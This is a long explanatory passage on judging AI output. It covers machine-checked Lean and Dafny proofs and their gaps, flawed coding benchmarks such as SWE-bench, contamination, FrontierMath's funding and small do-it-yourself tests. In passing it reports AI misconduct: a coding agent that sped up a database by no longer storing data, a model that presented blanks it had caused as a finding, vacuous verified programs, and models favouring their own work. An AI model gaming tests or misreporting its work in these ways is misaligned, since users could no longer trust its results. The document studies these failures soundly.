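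AI judges have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading models, acting as judges, provide only about as much information as two independent ones, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement is more informative, because in one study the paper cites, most of the answers the checkers disagreed on were wrong.

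## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave unchecked

A second chatbot may miss the same error as the first. A proof assistant, by contrast, is a program that applies fixed rules to every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a persuasive but faulty argument doesn't get through. Lean, the language of the Riemann hypothesis proof, is one example.

### How Lean checks a proof

A complete theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

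```
theorem demo : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement that 2 plus 2 equals 4 comes before the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, which tells Lean to work out both sides and check that they match. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, Lean rejects the file.

Longer proofs combine many steps, and each must follow from a basic rule or an earlier theorem. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof must pass the kernel, a small part of Lean that does the final checking. It doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a chatbot wrote the proof, or how many wrong attempts came first. A reader can therefore accept a proof of 17 million lines without following it, but still has to know that the kernel works, that the proof uses no extra assumptions and that the theorem is stated as intended.

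### A bug in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, with help from an AI, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was false, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

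Users can protect themselves by running a second checker written by other people. This time it didn't help, because the false proof also passed a week-old version of Nanoda, the main independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura described several. An AI had searched the Lean kernel for more mistakes, and Nanoda caught all the ones the AI found. Nobody had relied on a false proof in those cases, but they suggest that an up-to-date second checker is worth running.

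*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close supervision, along with a proof that the kernel never accepts contradictory mathematics, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Mathematicians used this kernel to check the Riemann hypothesis proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

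### What the theorem says and what it assumes

For most users, a theorem that doesn't say what they think it says is a likelier problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses a statement much like this one:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem, which it resembles, is only about positive numbers. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, but a working kernel will never accept a proof of it.

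A mistake that makes a statement too strong often comes to light when the proof fails. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it is easier to prove than the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counted 290 results with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a smaller result from the same paper.

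Xena's advice prompted an internal review of the 26 Lean proofs on the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*. Six proof-checking kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the proofs established.

Comparing the two versions of a theorem can be hard even for experts. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, now has a Lean proof. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Non-experts can't make this comparison themselves, but they can ask who has made it.

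The written proof may also differ from the one in Lean. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. A Lean proof of the right statement still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written proof is sound.

Extra assumptions are easier to find. An author can declare any statement to be an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof, or write `sorry` in place of a missing step. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on `sorry`. Lean has three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, so someone who can't read the proof can still notice any other name on the list.

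For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny wrote six flawed files to see which checks would expose them. Listing the axioms each proof used exposed two, and a fresh check exposed a third, which had skipped Lean's kernel. The other three passed every automatic check. They relied on misleading definitions or types, which only a person reading them would notice.

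### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts whole numbers from smallest to largest, with a proof that it works. The AI supplies this:

```
def mySort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (l : List Nat) :
    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a program that takes any list and returns `[]`, the empty list. The theorem is that no number in the program's result is larger than one that comes after it. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so the theorem is true and its proof is very short. The proof needs no extra axioms and no bug in the kernel, even though the program throws away all the data.

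The theorem left out the requirement to keep the original items, which is easy to get slightly wrong. Here is what four programs might return for the list 3, 1, 3:

| Result | In order? | Every number from the list appears? | Each appears as often as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If we required only that every number appear, a program could drop the second 3. The first and last requirements together are enough, because only one list satisfies both.

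Even this specification may not fit the job. If the marketer's spreadsheet has dates next to the sales figures, the specification needs to cover whole rows. Otherwise, a program could sort the sales column and leave the dates where they were. The column would be in order with nothing missing, as proved, but most of the figures could be next to the wrong dates.

A user can look for such gaps by making up a bad result, such as an empty list for the input 3, 1, 3, and checking whether the specification allows it. This takes some imagination, but the user doesn't need to be able to read the proof.

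### What the Fourier transform proof covers

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. MRI scanners and mobile phones compute it with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a method published in 1965 that takes about N log N operations for N samples. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that, in the standard theoretical model, the minimum number of operations is about N√(log N). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the result and what its Lean proof includes.

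The model is a circuit made of gates. Each gate takes two numbers that are already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. The Lean proof establishes two things about the number of gates in a circuit that computes the Fourier transform:

- It must be at least a fixed multiple of N × (log N)^(1/2).
- About N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough, where ε can be any positive number, however small.

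The proof also covers circuits that process many signals at once, which need the same amount of computation per signal. It doesn't cover another result in the paper, on multiplying polynomials, so that result depends on the written argument.

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone's phone will run faster. The gates can use constants of any size, and the model leaves out the time spent moving data, which dominates in real programs. With a million samples, N log N is roughly 20 million operations and N√(log N) is roughly 4.5 million, so a perfect program could cut the number of operations by a factor of four or five at most, even before allowing for the unknown multiples in the formulas.

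OpenAI put the definitions and statements in a short file that people can read separately from the long proof, and Maier found that they match the paper. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the whole proof on a Mac in about four hours and found no added axioms. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3 to test whether the check would reject a wrong version, and it did. None of this required following the argument in the 41-page paper.

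### Correct proofs that few people understand

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, the mathematician Harvey (2026) remarks that OpenAI's employees mostly don't understand the mathematics papers they released in October. Harvey had long discussions with Claude to understand the multiplication paper. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome a large effort to translate mathematics into formal proofs, but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

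The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee worried about getting too many submissions, and about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions on their own papers. Each author may now appear on at most five submissions, which STOC makes public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

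Authors must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, so a correct proof of an important theorem could be rejected. That is defensible for a conference where researchers meet to learn from each other, but the video tests the authors' understanding, not whether the theorem is true. The videos stay private, so outsiders can't use them to judge a paper.

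Even with the limit of five, STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. There might have been more without the limit.

### Students proving programs correct with ChatGPT

Similar tools can check programs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer can use an "ensures" clause to specify what must be true of the result. The verifier then tries to prove that the program satisfies the clause for every permitted input.

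Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, gave two Dafny problems to 14 master's students who were taking a course on such methods. Each student had up to 30 minutes per problem and could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, for only one of them. The researchers varied which problem that was and whether it came first. In one part of each problem, students wrote code to meet a specification that the researchers supplied. In the other, they started from a description in English and wrote both the specification and the code. The table shows average grades out of 20:

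| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | 9.90 | 19.52 |
| Write the specification and the code | 8.82 | 15.26 |
| Both parts | 9.36 | 17.39 |

All 14 students passed with ChatGPT, and only five passed without it. But on the part where they wrote both the specification and the code, students with ChatGPT scored about three points lower for the specification, which the verifier can't check, than for the code. Only two of them got a fully verified solution to this part without much work of their own, compared with seven on the code-only part.

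Half of the students trusted ChatGPT's answers and half didn't. Two of those who trusted them said they could check its suggestions with Dafny, which is a better reason for trust than how confident the answers sound. One student scored zero without ChatGPT and 19 with it, but still distrusted it. Another received a correct solution, didn't realise it was correct and asked for changes.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and 14 students is a small group. The students had also studied Dafny, so people who have never seen a formal specification would probably find it harder to get good results.

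### What AI-written programs prove

Newer models pass verifiers' checks much more often. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate on DafnyBench, a test in which models fill in missing parts of proofs, rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the best single model in a later study.

A verifier's approval can still mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write small programs using a method from 2025. The verifier Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of those accepted had no ensures clause at all, so Dafny had checked matters such as whether the program eventually stops, but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to the separate specification. Most of the programs passed their tests, so the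 code was usually fine, but verification added little to what the tests had already shown.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires a link to the specification. Even then, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed on another. Weak specifications may be one reason. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires a result of at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. Some failures may have had other causes, such as an error in translating the verified program into another language. Many attempts never reached full verification, including more than three-quarters of those on the second benchmark.

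A narrower guarantee can still be valuable. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years, and found bugs that had long gone unnoticed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where data enters the libraries. They rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a computer.

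Fuzz testing tries many inputs, and a proof like this covers every input within its limits, but neither shows whether the results are right.

### Everyday tasks with and without a specification

Proofs are most useful to non-experts when the requirement is short and non-experts can understand it. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a file compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original exactly. Backup software could carry a similar guarantee. A loan calculator could come with a proof that the last payment brings the balance to zero, apart from rounding, but the borrower would still have to say when the first payment is due. Ana's budget app could have a proof that it shows each user only their own purchases. That proof would have to include the database's access rules, because the page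 alone can't stop a stranger from reading the data.

Important requirements may be so obvious that nobody writes them down. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by having it stop storing the data. The database still passed the tests, and a proof that covered only what the tests covered would have missed the problem too.

Some developers want people to spend their time on the requirements and rely on a proof to check the code. With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype made with Microsoft Research, a team agrees on what the software should do before an agent writes it. A verifier then checks the agent's proof, and tests cover the parts that a proof can't. A non-expert using such a tool would still need an AI to translate their wishes into formal language, and would have to judge the translation from a plain-English description or from examples.

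Many requests have no formal specification. Nobody can write a formula for a budget app that is pleasant to use, or for a summary that keeps the important points of a report. A proof could show that a sales forecast follows a particular statistical method, but not that next month's sales will match the forecast. The marketer's average can be specified exactly only once the marketer has decided what a blank day means.

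## Independent testing and how far the tests can be trusted

Most users will never have a proof to rely on, and they can't tell from a single reply how often a chatbot gets that kind of question wrong. To find out, someone has to give it many questions with known answers and count the mistakes, and most non-experts depend on other people to do this.

A developer that tests its own product has a reason to want a high score, but independence depends on more than who publishes the result. Whoever pays for a test may influence which results are published. Anyone who has the questions and answers beforehand can train a model on them. The people who run the model choose its tools, time limit and number of attempts, and the graders decide what counts as right. Leaving out failures can mislead readers even when every published figure is accurate. For example, a model that averages 70% will typically,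 by luck alone, score about 80% on the best of ten 50-question tests.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in METR's study of maintainers, is a filtered version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark in which some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems reviewed by three software engineers, and kept 500. AI developers then routinely reported their scores on these 500 when they released new models.

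Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), about 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so the true share may be higher. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

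In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One set of hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these problems came from a change that had repaired three faults in a function for solving equations, but the description mentioned only that the function could miss zero as a solution. Models often fixed this fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

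### Models that had seen the answers

The other problem was contamination, meaning that a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench's tasks come from public code, which many developers use to train their models.

OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web software involved, had added this setting in about version 4.1. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by slightly less than that in six months.

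To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 produced one fix exactly from a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another task word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human fix for a task, down to the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores, since a model may remember a fix it could also have worked out. A household budget app made to one person's design has no official solution to remember, so a score that comes partly from memory overstates what the model can do for that person.

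OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### The replacement was faulty too

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark also. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

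These counts cast doubt on the top score. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, so the model may have passed without fully solving them. In others, it may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorised it from training data. OpenAI had earlier found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified.

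OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, because it sells models that compete on these benchmarks and chooses which scores to advertise. But outsiders can check its examples against the public tasks, and both audits reflected badly on OpenAI itself, which had put together SWE-bench Verified and urged other companies to use SWE-bench Pro.

### How strict and weak tests distort a score

Suppose a hidden test requires the marketer's script to be called `average_sales`. A correct script with another name will fail, which makes the model look worse than it is. A test can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a script that mishandles blanks will pass if the test only tries the sales figures 10, 20 and 30.

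A benchmark can contain both. Let t be the share of tasks that a model really solves, a the share of tasks whose tests reject everything, and b the share whose tests accept everything. If these faults have nothing to do with how hard a task is, then

score = t(1 − a − b) + b

With a at 15% and b at 10%, the scores come out like this:

| Tasks the model really solves | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
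| 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 100% | 85% |

The faults raise the weakest model's score, lower the scores of the strongest models, and shrink the gap between models. A model that solves 40% of the problems and one that solves 80% would appear to be 30 points apart instead of 40. Real tests are seldom this extreme, but the effect is similar.

Weak tests are the worse problem for a non-expert, who may trust a model because its wrong answers passed. They are also harder to find, because people mostly recheck failures, as with the physics answers in TheoPhysEval. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that pass everything. In SWE-bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

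### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Faults like these are common outside programming too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on benchmarks done with help from 29 experts, found that "almost all articles have weaknesses in at least one area" (quoted in The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*).

Wrong answer keys are one such weakness. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Yue and Vance gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had the wrong answer in the key. Those 63 are only about 1% of all the questions, so they hardly affect a model that scores 60%, but they could account for a fifth of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 95%.

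Researchers at Stanford look for faulty questions by picking out those that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then examines these questions, followed by a person. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, reports that 84% of the questions flagged in nine benchmarks had flaws. This method, too, is best at finding questions that make models look worse than they are.

Non-experts can at least look up whether anyone has audited a benchmark. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a series of public reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch's latest reviews had rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and couldn't judge four others because their makers had published too little. In Quanta Magazine's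 interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarking, says he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

### Who runs the model

Even a sound benchmark can give the same model different scores, depending on how the test is run. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it uses the 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers. It also cuts off the internet and deletes each project's later history so that the model can't look up the human fix. Without these precautions, a model might raise its score by copying that fix.

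The model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and passes its commands to the computer. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A published score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, and the chatbot a user opens in a browser may have a different scaffold.

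Developers' own figures aren't always inflated. Epoch AI compared them with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%. Mistral had reported 48.6% for one of its models, and Epoch measured 51.3%. Chance could explain both differences. But testers have fewer decisions to make with multiple-choice questions than with programming tasks, so developers' and independent results may not agree as closely on code.

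### FrontierMath's funding

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, shows how a test can be only partly independent. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when other models scored less than 2%. The public learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote problems had not been told about the funding.

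Epoch apologised, and in January 2025 it set out the terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

| Question | Arrangement in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | OpenAI, apart from a pilot that Nat Friedman funded |
| Who held the problems? | OpenAI owned the 300 it had commissioned and had the solutions, except for a set of 50 |
| Who could run the test? | Epoch could test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems |
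| Who could publish the results? | Epoch could publish its own evaluations |
| Who could disclose the funding? | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to make it public |

A verbal agreement covered the rest of the problems. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on them. OpenAI said it had not used them even to guide the development of o3. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but told readers that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the 50 withheld problems.

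Those 50 questions were not completely secret either. Romer, an economist, objects in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see the questions, and that only the solutions would be hidden. He is right that this is weaker than a test nobody at OpenAI has seen, because the company could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. Withholding the solutions still makes cheating slower and more expensive.

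It also allows a comparison between problems whose solutions OpenAI held and equally hard ones whose solutions it didn't. If a model did much better on the first kind, that would suggest contamination. But with only 50 problems of the second kind, the comparison can detect only a large difference. Suppose a model that can solve 60% of such problems takes 250 of the first kind and 50 of the second. Chance alone will often separate the two scores by several percentage points, and only a gap of about 15 points would be statistically significant.

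OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, as Epoch AI discloses on the benchmark's page. This matters most when comparing the scores of OpenAI's models with those of its rivals, which lack that access. It matters less for judging whether AI can now solve hard problems, because results on the unpublished physics calculations in TheoPhysEval also suggest that it can.

### A test on real work

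Epoch's tests on its own regular work are closer to what users ask for. The tasks include designing a chart, analysing data and planning an experiment, and the staff grade the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that such a score is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every one of these pieces of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models. A non-expert reading that report would have had no reason to suspect that the set-up had caused them.

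No model met Epoch's standard on any task in the November round, though two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in that round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on the index that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. The index would therefore not have helped someone choose between them for this kind of work. Models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a chatbot grade itself.

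This study is more independent than a developer's own tests, since Epoch chose the tasks, graded the work and published the failures. OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch still reported that OpenAI's best model came well behind a rival's. However, the tasks come from a single research group with its own taste in charts and articles. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. The remaining tasks were therefore still difficult for models, and a user with simpler needs may get much better results.

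### What an average says about one answer

A benchmark score is an average over questions that someone else chose. Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of routine questions correctly and 60% of unusual ones. On a benchmark of 900 routine questions and 100 unusual ones, it gets 951 right and scores about 95%. The average error rate is therefore about 5%, but a user's risk of error is 1% with a routine question and 40% with an unusual one, and a non-expert may not know which kind they have.

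An overall figure can also hide differences between subjects. Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, although Claude did better on software. Even within one subject, a model's weaknesses can be hard to find. Mollick writes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

Most benchmarks leave out the user. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies, criticises one-off tests for ignoring how people interact with AI systems. In practice, a user may word the request badly, forget to include a file or talk the chatbot into a mistake.

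### Running a small test at home

People can partly make up for this by testing a chatbot on their own kind of problem. They need answers they trust, but they don't have to solve the problems themselves. The marketer could use 20 weeks of past sales for which an accountant has already worked out the averages. A student could make up equations and check the chatbot's solutions by substituting them back in. Problems from a popular textbook are less suitable, because the answers may have been in the chatbot's training data.

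The test should include awkward cases, such as weeks with blanks or refunds, about as often as they occur in real work. The marketer should write down what counts as correct before starting, use the usual model and settings, and open a new conversation for each week so that a correction in one doesn't help with the next. The marketer should count every failure, including those that look like bad luck.

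Suppose the chatbot gets all 20 right. If its true error rate is e, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance of this is (1 − e)²⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a perfect result still allows an error rate of about 14%, or one answer in seven, at 95% confidence. Longer tests narrow the range slowly:

| Right answers, with no mistakes | Highest error rate still allowed |
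|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One mistake in 20 would raise the limit to about 22%. A small test also makes it hard to tell which of two good chatbots is better. If one gets 20 out of 20 and the other gets 17, the difference could be due to chance. When two equally good chatbots make three mistakes between them, the same one makes all three about 23% of the time.

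A 20-question test is much better at exposing a bad chatbot than at confirming a good one. A chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time has only a 0.3% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly, so an afternoon's work is enough to rule it out for that job. The result applies only to problems like those in the test. For example, calculating 20 averages correctly is almost no evidence that a chatbot can forecast next year's sales.

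If the marketer plans to use the same script every week, testing the script makes more sense than testing the chatbot that wrote it. The script stays the same until someone edits it, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot at any time, and the marketer would then have to run the 20 questions again.
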